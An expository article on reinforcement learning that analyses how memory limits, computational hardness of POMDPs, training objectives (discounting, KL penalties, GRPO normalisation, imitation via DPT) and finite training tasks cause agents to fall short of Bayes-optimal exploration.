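The theorem gives the memory needed to reproduce a calculation, which differs from the memory needed to act well. An agent whose value estimates are badly wrong can still choose the right arm if it ranks the arms correctly. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to choosing actions, so their error rate can't be treated as a representation loss.

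Their experiments also illustrate the difference between what a network can represent and what it learns. When they trained transformers to compress the context themselves, the error stopped falling after the first few tokens and stayed above 0.5 even with 24. Hand-built 24-token contexts had errors of 0.10 and 0.03.

### Why the best action can be hard to compute

Even a policy with perfect memory can take too long to compute the best action. The main results concern partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a class of problems that includes games with a hidden task.

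*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that when the agent sees the whole state, an optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. When part of the state is hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for PSPACE-complete problems.

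Planning with no observations is probably easier than planning with partial observations, because the agent needs only a fixed list of actions rather than a response to every history it might encounter. Planning with no observations is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that there is most likely no way to run an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory at each step, even after unlimited computation beforehand. Training is a form of computation beforehand, so for some families of problems, probably no amount of training can produce a network of manageable size and speed that always acts optimally.

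A hidden task can be as hard to deal with as hidden states in general, even though the task stays the same throughout the game. We can draw the outcomes of all a problem's chance events before play begins and call the list of outcomes "the task". Simulators commonly do this with a random seed that fixes every later chance event. The policy's expected reward is the same either way, so the hard problems with hidden states reappear as distributions over tasks. This argument needs an enormous number of tasks, though, and doesn't cover a distribution over two or three.

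The problem is harder if play can continue forever, because no algorithm can then always determine correctly whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches a given target value. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that this question is undecidable under all the main ways of adding up rewards.

This matters less in practice than it sounds. A game of fixed length has finitely many histories, so a computer could in principle check them all. With discounting, it can ignore all steps after a certain point and lose little total reward. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the discounted rewards after the first 200 steps total less than 0.001.

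### What worst-case results leave open

A hardness result means that no efficient method handles every problem in a class, but any particular problem may still be easy. The ten-pull game, for example, is partially observable, and solving it took a few lines of arithmetic. Even when an exactly optimal policy is hard to find, an efficient policy may get almost as much reward on the problems people care about.

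*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich and colleagues, 2022) shows that near-optimal planning is much easier when different beliefs about the hidden state lead to noticeably different observations. The paper's algorithm plans backwards from the last step, using only a short window of recent actions and observations. It can drop old observations because new ones keep supplying the same information. It runs in quasipolynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

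*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) extends this to a broader condition that is easier to check, and also gives an upper limit on memory. For a fixed accuracy, the memory retained during play grows no faster than (log K)², where K is at least as large as the number of steps, states, observations and actions. Whether less memory would be enough is an open question.

The 2022 condition requires observations to be informative whatever the agent does. The ten-pull game doesn't meet it, because pulling the safe arm reveals nothing about the other arm. Exploration matters most when some actions reveal much more than others, so the result is less reassuring about unknown tasks than about cases such as a robot with a noisy camera.

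The Gittins index is an exception to the general difficulty of computing optimal exploration. It gives optimal play in infinite-horizon discounted bandits with independent arms, and Mikulik and colleagues note that the indices can be computed in polynomial time.

With ten arms that pay 0 or 1, there are about 138 billion combinations of success and failure counts after at most 20 pulls, but only 231 for a single arm. If all the arms start with the same prior belief, a table of 231 index values is enough to choose optimally in any of those 138 billion situations. This works because pulling one arm neither changes the others nor gives information about them. If two arms tend to be good together, or if a choice moves the agent to a new place, choosing by index is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The agent still has to remember every arm's counts, so the saving is only in computation.

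### When a small memory makes the best policy harder to find

One way to simplify the full problem is to give the agent no memory and look for the best policy that reacts only to the current observation. There are far fewer such policies, but *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman (1994) that finding the best one is NP-hard, even when the designer knows every probability and reward. With A actions and O possible observations, there are A^O deterministic policies of this kind, too many to check one by one in all but small problems.

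How much reward these policies lose depends on the problem. According to the same work, they do fairly well in many partially observable problems. But in an example from Kaelbling (1996), where an agent is looking for a printer, every deterministic policy without memory takes an infinite number of steps on average. Choosing at random can help. If two corridors look the same but need opposite turns, an agent that always turns left may never arrive, but one that picks a direction at random eventually will.

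Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, show how badly training can do on a tiny problem of this kind. They wanted policies that were small decision trees, because people can read them. Their grid has four squares, with a goal in the bottom right corner. One question is enough to move optimally. If the agent is in the left half, it should go right, and otherwise it should go down.

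An agent learning such a tree can either move or ask a question about its position, and it sees only the answers it has received since its last move. The designers give it a small reward for each question, which controls the trade-off between keeping the tree simple and earning reward in the grid. Kohler and colleagues calculated the value of the candidate trees by hand and found that the one-question tree is best when the reward for each question is between 0 and 1.

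With a reward of 0.5 per question, the standard algorithm Q-learning almost always ended with a tree that asks nothing and makes the same move everywhere, instead of the optimal tree. Kohler and colleagues then tried a wide range of training settings. Q-learning found the optimal tree in only 3 per cent of runs, whereas it found the optimal policy in 50 per cent of runs when the agent could see its position. Both rates include runs with poor settings, so a careful engineer should not expect either one, and the difference between them matters more.

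This happens because Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action after each observation, as though every observation were a state with a fixed meaning. But "no answers yet" could correspond to any of the four squares, and how often it corresponds to each one depends on the policy. If the agent changes its action after one observation, the values of its actions after other observations change too, so the values Q-learning is trying to estimate keep changing as it learns.

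Kohler and colleagues tested this diagnosis with tasks in which the next square is random whatever the agent does. The policy then has no influence on which square produced an observation, and training consistently found the optimal tree. Algorithms given the true position during training also did better on the original grid than those without it, but they still failed most of the time.

Restricting the policy to trees does not reduce the reward available from the grid itself, because the one-question tree makes the best move from every square, so the failure is a search loss. A limit on memory can therefore lower reward even when a good policy fits within it, by making that policy harder to find. Mikulik and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their prediction tasks. Layers three units wide would have been enough in principle, but they used 32 units because the smallest networks took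 longer to train and improved less steadily.

### The best program for the machine

Comparing a trained network with a policy that no real machine could run may seem unfair, and Russell and Subramanian argued as much in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They define an agent as a program running on a particular machine, and call it bounded-optimal if no other program for that machine has a higher expected score in the agent's environment. Time spent computing affects the score because the environment keeps changing in the meantime. By this standard, an agent that averages 6.15 because its machine can't factor the long number in time does not fall short.

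I think this is the right standard for judging a designer who can't change the machine, but it is less useful for explaining the Bayes gap. It doesn't count reward lost to hardware limits, so someone choosing how much memory to buy can't use it to estimate how much reward the extra memory could bring.

Even with the best possible weights, a network may also not be the best program its machine could run. A machine that runs a large network could instead store the 231 Gittins indices, and might earn more reward in a bandit. Some of the representation loss may therefore come from the choice of network, and a different program could remove that part without new hardware.

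Finding a bounded-optimal policy is also computationally hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that, for partially observable problems with a finite number of steps, calculating the exact expected reward of a policy with a short description is already intractable in the worst case. Finding the best such policy is harder still, though probably not as hard as the unrestricted problem. A simulator avoids the first difficulty by estimating a policy's reward over many games. But these estimates don't show whether a better policy of the same size exists, so a policy's distance from the best program for the machine is usually as uncertain as the Bayes gap.

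### What search at decision time recovers

The amount of computation per action can still change after training ends. An agent with a model of its environment can simulate possible futures before it acts, which is called search or planning at decision time. In the game with the number on the screen, enough extra time to factor the number would recover the whole 0.35.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how large the effect can be. Its network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The program then uses those estimates to guide a search through possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured its strength with and without this search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The network scored 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games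 in four.

Search added 2,130 rating points without changing the network's weights. The network alone was nearly as strong as the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. That version used search and was rated 3,144.

Representation loss can't explain the whole gain from search, because search also corrects mistakes that better training of the same network might have removed. Elo ratings also don't measure the distance to perfect play, and opponents have since found ways to beat strong Go programs even when those programs search. But the comparison shows that a trained network's first choice can be far worse than the choice reached by using the same network with more time to search.

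Go also has no hidden task, because both players can see the board and know the rules. An agent facing an unknown task has to search over what it might learn as well as what might happen. The 2012 sample-based search algorithm does this by drawing a possible task from the current belief for each future it simulates. This requires a model of the tasks at run time and a way to draw tasks that fit the history, and an ordinary trained policy has neither.

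Search can't recover information the agent has forgotten. If the agent tested an arm and forgot that it gave a reward of 0, it will test the arm again, however many futures it simulates.

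## When the training objective differs from the reward

A policy with enough memory and computing time can still fall short if the training algorithm maximises something other than expected reward. The reward function supplies a number at each step, but the algorithm may discount that number, subtract a penalty from it, rescale it or replace it with examples of good actions. Perfect training then produces the best policy for the resulting objective, and the reward lost by following that policy is the objective loss.

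### Discounts and short horizons

Suppose the algorithm discounts rewards in the ten-pull game, so that each pull's reward counts γ times as much as the previous one's. The weights on the ten pulls then sum to S = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹ instead of 10. Always playing safe scores 0.5S, and testing on the first pull scores 0.65S − 0.35. Testing scores higher only if S is more than 7/3, which requires γ to be above about 0.57. If γ is lower, as in the earlier example where it was 0.5, a perfectly trained policy never tests and earns 1.15 fewer undiscounted points per game than one that does.

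*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives an example in which an agent can have a reward of 1 at once or a reward of 2 two steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth only 0.5, so the best policy for the discounted objective is the worst one for total reward. Designers rarely choose a factor this low, and a higher one solves this case, but the problem returns if the delay is long enough. At γ = 0.99, an agent will not give up 1 point now to gain 5 points 200 steps later, because it values those 5 points at 0.67. Exploration often requires giving up reward now for a benefit that arrives much later.

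Designers still use discounting because it makes learning easier. Nota and Thomas explain that it is hard to estimate how an action affects rewards far in the future, and that a discount shortens the period the algorithm has to consider. Designers accept some loss from training on a different objective in exchange for less noisy estimates.

A fixed cut-off has a similar effect. If the algorithm credits each pull only with its own reward and that of the next pull, testing is worth 0.95 and playing safe is worth 1, so the trained policy never tests. Extending the cut-off by one pull makes testing the better choice and recovers the full 1.15 points.

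Cut-offs can also arise by accident when learning spans several episodes. Suppose we divide the ten pulls into five episodes of two pulls, with the same arm throughout and a policy that keeps its memory between episodes. If the algorithm credits each action only with rewards from the same episode, testing always appears to lose 0.05, because the algorithm leaves out the rewards that the information would bring in later episodes. The trained policy averages 5.0, although it has enough memory to carry out the Bayes-optimal policy.

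Beck and colleagues avoid this by defining the objective as the sum of returns over all the episodes that an agent spends in one task. The discount restarts in each episode, so later episodes count as much as earlier ones. With γ = 0.5, the best policy for the five short episodes then tests on the second pull of the first episode, because that pull has half the weight of the first and a failed test there lowers the return less. This policy averages 6.0 points, so the objective loss is 0.15. If the discount continued through all ten pulls, the loss would be 1.15.

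### Updates that follow no objective

So far the algorithm has maximised some definite quantity, even if it was the wrong one. Many policy-gradient methods do not necessarily do even that. For the discounted objective, the correct direction in which to change the weights is

∇J_γ = E[ Σ γ^t · ψ_t · Q_t ], summed over time steps t

Here ψ_t is the change in the weights that makes the action at step t more likely, and Q_t is the expected discounted reward from that step onwards. The factor γ^t gives later decisions less influence on the update. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 has less than 1 per cent of the influence of the first one, so an algorithm that kept this factor would learn very slowly from the later parts of an episode. Nota and Thomas examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them omit γ^t.

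They prove that the remaining formula need not be the gradient of any function. If the updates to two weights are the slopes of a single surface, the first slope must change with the second weight at the same rate as the second slope changes with the first weight. In their example, an agent has to make the right choice twice in a row to earn a reward of 1, and a separate weight controls each choice. The first rate is γ times the second, so the two are equal only if γ = 1. With any discount, the updates in this example are therefore not the gradient of any function.

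In another of their examples, an agent chooses twice between actions A and B, and a single weight sets the probability of A both times. Choosing A earns 1 the first time and −2 the second time, followed by 100. Choosing B earns the same amounts with the signs reversed. Always choosing A therefore gives a total of 99. It also gives the higher first reward, the only one that counts if γ = 0. But without the factor γ^t, the algorithm gives full weight to the immediate reward of the second choice, which favours B twice as strongly as the first reward favours A. Training therefore moves towards always choosing B, for a total of −99. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar examples exist for long problems with ordinary discounts.

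Making one weight control two different choices is less artificial than it may seem, because an agent that can't see the whole state often has to respond in the same way to different situations, and so does any network too small to treat them separately.

In a revision of October 2026, Nota and Thomas limit the result to the basic update, averaged over episodes played with the current policy. It doesn't automatically apply to complete algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which modify that update. The basic update is also a true gradient in some problems, including all those with one-step episodes. Methods that leave out the factor work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas consider it an open question why. The proof removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that typical training runs lose much reward.

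It also complicates the division of the Bayes gap into four losses, because π_objective, the best policy for the training objective, is undefined when an algorithm has no objective. A reasonable substitute is the policy that the updates would converge to without sampling noise, if they converge.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

When developers fine-tune a language model with rewards, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The objective that Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, print for GRPO, a common fine-tuning method, includes such a term. For a single choice among actions with values Q(a), the penalised objective is

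Σ π(a) · Q(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy π and the reference π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π_β(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this definition for Q(a) and put the result into the objective, the objective becomes

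β · log Z − β · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π_β(a))

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the divergence between π and π_β, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. So π_β is the best policy under this objective. It multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(Q(a)/β), which raises the probability of better actions without making the choice certain.

Suppose the penalty applies to a single choice at the start of the ten-pull game, between testing at once (worth 6.15) and playing safe throughout (worth 5.0). If the reference policy tests 1 per cent of the time, the trained policy's odds of testing are (0.01/0.99) · exp(1.15/β).

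| Penalty strength β | Chance of testing | Average total | Objective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5.04 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.11 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 5.87 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 6.15 | less than 0.01 |

A policy that always tested would incur a penalty of β · log(100), or about 4.6β. At β = 1, this is four times the gain in reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β. If the reference policy never tests, the trained policy never tests either, at any β above zero.

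Developers have good reasons to accept this loss. A second model that grades the answers can give high scores to strange text unlike anything in its training data, and the penalty discourages such text. That reason doesn't apply when the reward function is good. But a penalty can also preserve abilities that the training tasks don't exercise and keep training stable by limiting how far the policy drifts.

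A bonus for random choices, like the one Mikulik and colleagues gave their bandit agents, is mathematically the same penalty with a reference that gives every action equal probability. It does much less harm here: with β = 0.2 and a reference equally likely to test or play safe, the trained policy tests 99.7 per cent of the time. The large losses in the table come from combining a strong penalty with a reference that hardly ever makes the right choice.

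### Comparing rewards within a group

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) can change the objective even without a penalty. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the mean reward leaves the average update pointing in the right direction and only changes its length by a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the objective.

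In the ten-pull game, this division can eliminate exploration. Suppose all the runs in a group have the same hidden arm, as they would if the simulator started them from the same random seed. Some runs test the arm first, and the others play safe throughout. If the arm pays, the runs that test it finish 5 points ahead, and if it is a dud, they finish 0.5 points behind. On average, testing gains 0.3 · 5 − 0.7 · 0.5 = 1.15 points.

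The standard deviation of a group is proportional to the difference between its two totals, so dividing by it makes a lead of 5 points count as much as a deficit of 0.5. Testing loses in 70 per cent of groups, so training makes it rarer and the policy ends up at 5.0. A larger group doesn't help as long as all its games share one arm. If each game draws its own arm, a large group has nearly the same standard deviation every time, and the division does little harm. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division always leaves only the sign of the difference. Testing would therefore still disappear in groups of two, even if each game drew its own arm.

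In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found a distortion with the same cause in forecasting. They trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Stating the true probability is the best policy for that reward. All the answers in a group are scored against the same observed outcome, just as the games above share one arm.

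Their first experiment had 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO pushed the predictions to 0.01, the lowest available value, whenever the true probability was below one half, and to 0.99, the highest, whenever it was above. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.239 on average, compared with 0.002 without the division.

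The effect also appeared when Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with division by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was similar, at 67 and 68 per cent respectively, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. PPO, which does not use this division, also gave well-calibrated predictions.

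Overconfidence reinforces itself in this setting. Once most predictions in a group are above one half, their scores vary more when the answer turns out to be no than when it is yes. Dividing by this spread therefore shrinks the penalties for confident mistakes more than the rewards for confident successes, which pushes the predictions further towards one. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a method for training forecasting agents without this division, shows that dividing can also flatten the forecasts or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on how widely scores vary under each outcome.

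When answers are simply right or wrong and groups are large, the division makes GRPO maximise the average of 2 · arcsin(√p), where p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Under this objective, a small improvement at a 5 per cent success rate counts about 2.3 times as much as an equal improvement at 50 per cent. Bay and Yearick extend the result to groups of any size. They calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raises the easiest and hardest problems' share of the training signal from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent.

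The difference between the objectives changes the best policy only if improving on some questions means doing worse on others. Suppose a small network can either answer two equally common kinds of question correctly 60 per cent of the time each, or answer one kind correctly every time and the other 15 per cent of the time. The first option gives more correct answers overall, 60 per cent against 57.5. But the second scores higher on the arcsine objective, averaging 1.97 against 1.77, so GRPO pushes the network towards it. A network able to answer everything correctly would have the same best policy under both objectives.

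Hu and colleagues found that GRPO's advantage formula made little difference except on extremely hard problems. This may be because they trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on one mathematics problem at a time. With a single problem, there is no trade-off between problems, so any objective that rises with the success rate has the same best policy. Their experiment can show how fast and reliably the models learn, but it could not have revealed the loss from training on an objective that differs from the reward.

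Another reported bias comes from averaging only over groups that contain both right and wrong answers. On a hard question, such a group has more correct answers than usual, so its mean is too high and its correct answers get too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. Groups that are all right or all wrong contribute nothing to the update, but if the algorithm only subtracts the mean, counting them as zeros restores the correct average direction.

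GRPO's standard formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Short correct answers are therefore reinforced more per word than long ones, and long wrong answers are penalised less per word than short ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where the two tendencies roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a related method. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers were longer than right ones after GRPO training of a small Qwen model. This is consistent with the weaker penalty on long wrong answers, but it could also arise because hard questions lead to answers that are both long and wrong.

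### Imitating an expert who knows the task

Some methods train a network to imitate good actions instead of maximising reward. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) introduced one such method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). For each training task, the designers supply a record of past actions and rewards, together with the optimal action for that task. The network receives the record but not the identity of the task, and learns to predict the optimal action. In use, it samples each action from its predictions, then adds the action and the resulting reward to the record.

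The training loss is −log M(a* | D), where M(a* | D) is the probability the network gives the optimal action a* given the record D. Averaged over tasks, this loss is lowest when M(a | D) equals the probability, given D, that a is optimal. In a bandit, an agent that draws its actions from those probabilities is doing posterior sampling, because drawing a task from the belief and taking that task's best action gives the same probabilities. Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for problems with changing states as well, provided the network also takes as input the actions it has already taken in the current episode, so that it keeps acting on the same sampled task. The proof assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly.

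In the ten-pull game, imitating an informed expert therefore leads to testing with probability 0.3 and an objective loss of 0.33, as in the earlier example. If the network gives the untested arm probability q before any test, its average training loss is −0.3 · log q − 0.7 · log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.3, where it is 0.61. It rises to 1.64 at q = 0.9 and grows without limit as q approaches the Bayes-optimal value of 1. Better training, with more data or a larger network, therefore only brings q closer to 0.3.

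The objective loss is larger when the most useful action is one that an informed expert would never take. Suppose the game had a third option that gives 0.4 points and reveals whether the untested arm gives any. Using it on the first pull gives an expected 0.4 + 0.3 · 9 + 0.7 · 4.5 = 6.25 points, more than any other plan. But an expert who knows the task doesn't need the information and never chooses this option. The option therefore never appears as a label, so a perfectly trained DPT gives it zero probability, and the objective loss rises to 0.43.

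Performance also depends on how the network turns its predictions into actions. When it works from a fixed record, Lee and colleagues have it take the most probable action instead of sampling one from its predicted probabilities. If it followed that rule during the ten-pull game, it would always choose the safe arm and average 5.0.

The training records must also come from agents that do not know the task. If an informed expert had produced them, safe pulls would occur only in games with a dud arm, and the network would learn to treat a safe pull as proof of a dud. It would then never test the arm after making one safe pull itself.

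Aiming at posterior sampling can still be sensible. In five-armed bandits with noisy rewards, DPT performed about as well over 500 pulls as posterior sampling and another standard exploration method. When the payouts of different arms were related, it learned to use that structure without being given a description of it. It could also outperform the agents that produced its training data. Predicting labels is ordinary supervised learning, which avoids much of the difficulty of discovering good actions through trial and error.

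Lee and colleagues also compared DPT with RL², which trains directly on reward, in a dark room of 100 squares with a hidden goal. DPT reached a higher final return on goals that were absent from training. Since RL² has the better objective in principle, this suggests that easier training can help a method more than aiming at the wrong policy hurts it. However, the comparison was uneven because DPT could adapt over 40 episodes, while RL² was trained to adapt within four and was scored at the end of those four.

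### Whether trained networks reach posterior sampling

The proof that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling assumes perfect training. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether real networks act as posterior samplers, using two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet.

One condition is that records with the same relevant information lead to the same action probabilities. In a bandit that pays 0 or 1, the order of the payouts should not matter. In a bandit with Gaussian noise of known variance, only the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm should matter. Chen and colleagues sorted records by reward size, or replaced the rewards with others that had the same total for each arm, and checked whether the network's action probabilities changed on average. Each test covered 5,000 separately drawn bandits.

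The other condition is that a posterior sampler's action probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. In the ten-pull game, the sampler tests the unknown arm with probability 0.3. After a test, that probability becomes 1 in 30 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average is still 0.3. To check this condition, Chen and colleagues used networks to generate 5,000 continuations of a record and compared the average probabilities at the end with those at the start. The original DPT predicts only actions, so they built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns from optimal actions and their rewards, while GDPT learns to continue the records of a posterior sampler.

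All three networks failed every test of the first condition, in three kinds of bandit and with records of various lengths. DPT′ also failed every test of the second condition, and GDPT failed all but two. Sensitivity to order was not the main cause. Chen and colleagues redesigned DPT and DPT′ so that order could not matter, but both still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the test for drift.

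Yet some of these networks earned about as much as posterior sampling. In bandits with bell-shaped noise, GDPT's total regret was close to that of posterior sampling, and DPT′ chose arms of similar quality from fixed records. The original DPT did show a gap in reward.

These results are compatible because the tests and the reward measure different things. With 5,000 samples, a test can detect a very small average change in the action probabilities, but a tiny p-value doesn't measure how much reward is lost through that change. If two arms give almost the same reward, a network can choose between them with the wrong probabilities and lose very little. A network that has not learned posterior sampling can therefore fail the tests and still get similar reward.

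A Bayes-optimal policy can base its choices on the belief and the number of pulls left, so it need not respond to changes in the record that leave the belief the same. A policy that fails the first condition departs from that kind of policy as well as from posterior sampling. But a Bayes-optimal policy can fail the second condition. In the ten-pull game, it pulls the untested arm with probability 1 at the start and an average probability of 0.3 after the test, because the first pull was partly for information it now has. A test for drift can therefore reject a policy that earns more than posterior sampling as well as one that earns less.

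## Training on a finite set of tasks

Even an algorithm with the right objective has to estimate that objective from the tasks sampled in training. The finite-task loss arises when the best policy for those tasks performs poorly on the full distribution.

In the ten-pull game as described so far, this loss is unlikely. Testing is the best policy for a sample whenever more than one in eleven of its untested arms pays. With ten tasks, this fails only if none of the ten arms pays, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. But training needs far more tasks once the agent can tell individual tasks apart.

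### Memorising the training tasks

Suppose every copy of the game displays a label, such as a serial number, that has no connection with whether the untested arm pays. Training uses a fixed set of copies, and the untested arm pays in 30 per cent of them. A network with enough capacity can learn which arm is better for each label, go straight to that arm and average 6.5, the informed optimum. The simulator is accurate in each of these games, but the label identifies the task only within the training set.

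The training score doesn't depend on how the network responds to a new label. Suppose it does what it did in training and picks one arm for good, choosing the untested arm 30 per cent of the time regardless of the truth. Like the earlier agent that drew one task at the start and kept it for all ten pulls, it then averages

0.3 · (0.3 · 10) + 0.7 · 5 = 4.4

The memorising agent averages 4.4 points on games whose labels were not in training, 1.75 less than the Bayes-optimal policy's 6.15. In training, it averaged only 0.35 points more than that policy. If a share q of the games in use had labels from training, the memorising agent would average 4.4 + 2.1q, which is more than 6.15 only when q is above five-sixths.

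An agent could raise its average on new labels to about 5.35 by going back to the safe arm after a payout of 0. But a network that has memorised the labels never picks a dud in training, so it gets no practice at recovering from one. A network that memorised the old labels and tested the arm on new ones would score 6.5 in training, the same as the network that averages only 4.4 on new labels.

The 1.75 would count as search loss under the earlier rule for ties between policies, because one of the tied policies does well on new labels. Counting it as finite-task loss is more useful, because training on enough different labels would remove it.

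An agent can memorise a solution to each training task and recall it from any detail that identifies the task. A robot chef trained in 50 simulated kitchens could learn to recognise each kitchen by its wallpaper and remember where the pots are, and would then search badly in a kitchen with new wallpaper.

### How a visible task becomes partly hidden

In the labelled game, the agent lacks relevant information even in training, until it has memorised the labels. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), show that the same problem occurs when the agent can see everything relevant. They consider tasks in which a visible context, such as an image or a map, is fixed throughout an episode and determines how the environment behaves. The agent trains on some contexts and then encounters others. Their argument has four steps.

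1. Many possible environments agree with everything the agent saw in training but differ on new contexts. Each one is a complete set of rules covering every context.
2. A prior over environments, updated on the training data D, gives the probability that each of these environments is the real one.
3. In use, the agent sees the context but doesn't know which environment it is in. The environment stays the same throughout the episode, so the agent's experience can reveal something about it.
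4. This is a partially observable problem, in which each episode draws an environment M from those probabilities and doesn't tell the agent which one.

Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge. A policy's expected reward in this problem equals its expected reward in use, given the training data:

J_epistemic(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

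The policy with the highest expected reward in the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best possible choice after seeing that data. In the labelled game, an environment assigns a type of arm to every label, and training reveals some of these assignments. If the prior treats labels as unrelated, every new label still has a 0.3 chance of a paying arm, so the best policy uses its memory for old labels and tests the arm on new ones.

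The epistemic POMDP defines the right objective but doesn't provide a method for achieving it. The equation requires a correct prior over environments, but ordinary network training has no explicit prior. Calculating the updated probabilities is also impractical for most problems with images.

It also sets a lower standard than the Bayes gap. If a picture always determines its correct name, the Bayes-optimal policy for the full distribution names every picture correctly, but no training method could learn every name from a finite set of pictures. In that case, part of the finite-task loss is unavoidable with the available data, and the rest comes from training that doesn't account for the uncertainty that remains after seeing that data.

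### Guessing images and solving mazes

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game built from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees one picture and keeps naming categories until it is right or has used 20 guesses. It loses one point for each wrong guess. The researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network without memory that learns by Q-learning, on 10,000 pictures. They also gave it a record of every possible guess for every training picture, so poor exploration can't explain the result.

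The DQN chose the same category at every step, so on a new picture it was either right on its first guess or wrong 20 times. Two variants did better on new pictures, although all three performed equally well in training. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the categories from most to least likely.

Suppose the training data leaves a 0.64 chance that a picture shows a T-shirt and a 0.36 chance that it shows a coat.

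| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Say "T-shirt" every time | 7.2 |
| Best strategy without memory | 0.96 |
| Say "T-shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 |

The best strategy is to eliminate categories in order of probability, starting with the most likely. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, choosing each category with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that category. Here, this means saying "T-shirt" 57 per cent of the time. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is about the particular picture, so a general bonus for random choices is a poor substitute.

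*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* illustrates this with a branching path that has a goal at either the far left or the far right. An agent without memory should choose a side at random at the first fork and keep to it, which succeeds in half of all attempts. If there were ten forks and the agent also turned the wrong way 10 per cent of the time at each of the later nine, it would succeed in only 19 per cent of attempts.

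In an article also titled *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, Ghosh (2021) describes the same problem in mazes. The agent sees the whole maze from above, so the shortest route is visible, and in training it learns to take the step that looks best. In a new maze, it may misjudge a step and walk into a wall. What it sees doesn't change, so a policy without memory or randomness keeps making the same move and never gets out. An agent that learned from the failed step would try another direction.

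The doubt can also change which plan is best from the start. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. After training on a few zoos, it reads all of their maps perfectly, so the map is the better choice in every one of them. But if it can read only 90 per cent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better in new zoos.

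### An ensemble that keeps the doubt

Ghosh and colleagues developed LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) to approximate the epistemic POMDP. It samples several overlapping training sets from the available levels of a game and trains a separate policy on each. The differences between the policies roughly indicate what the training levels leave uncertain.

LEEP combines the policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, then rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.8, the combined policy goes left 53 per cent of the time. A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combined one. The combined policy has no memory, so it can hedge between possible actions but can't rule them out one by one.

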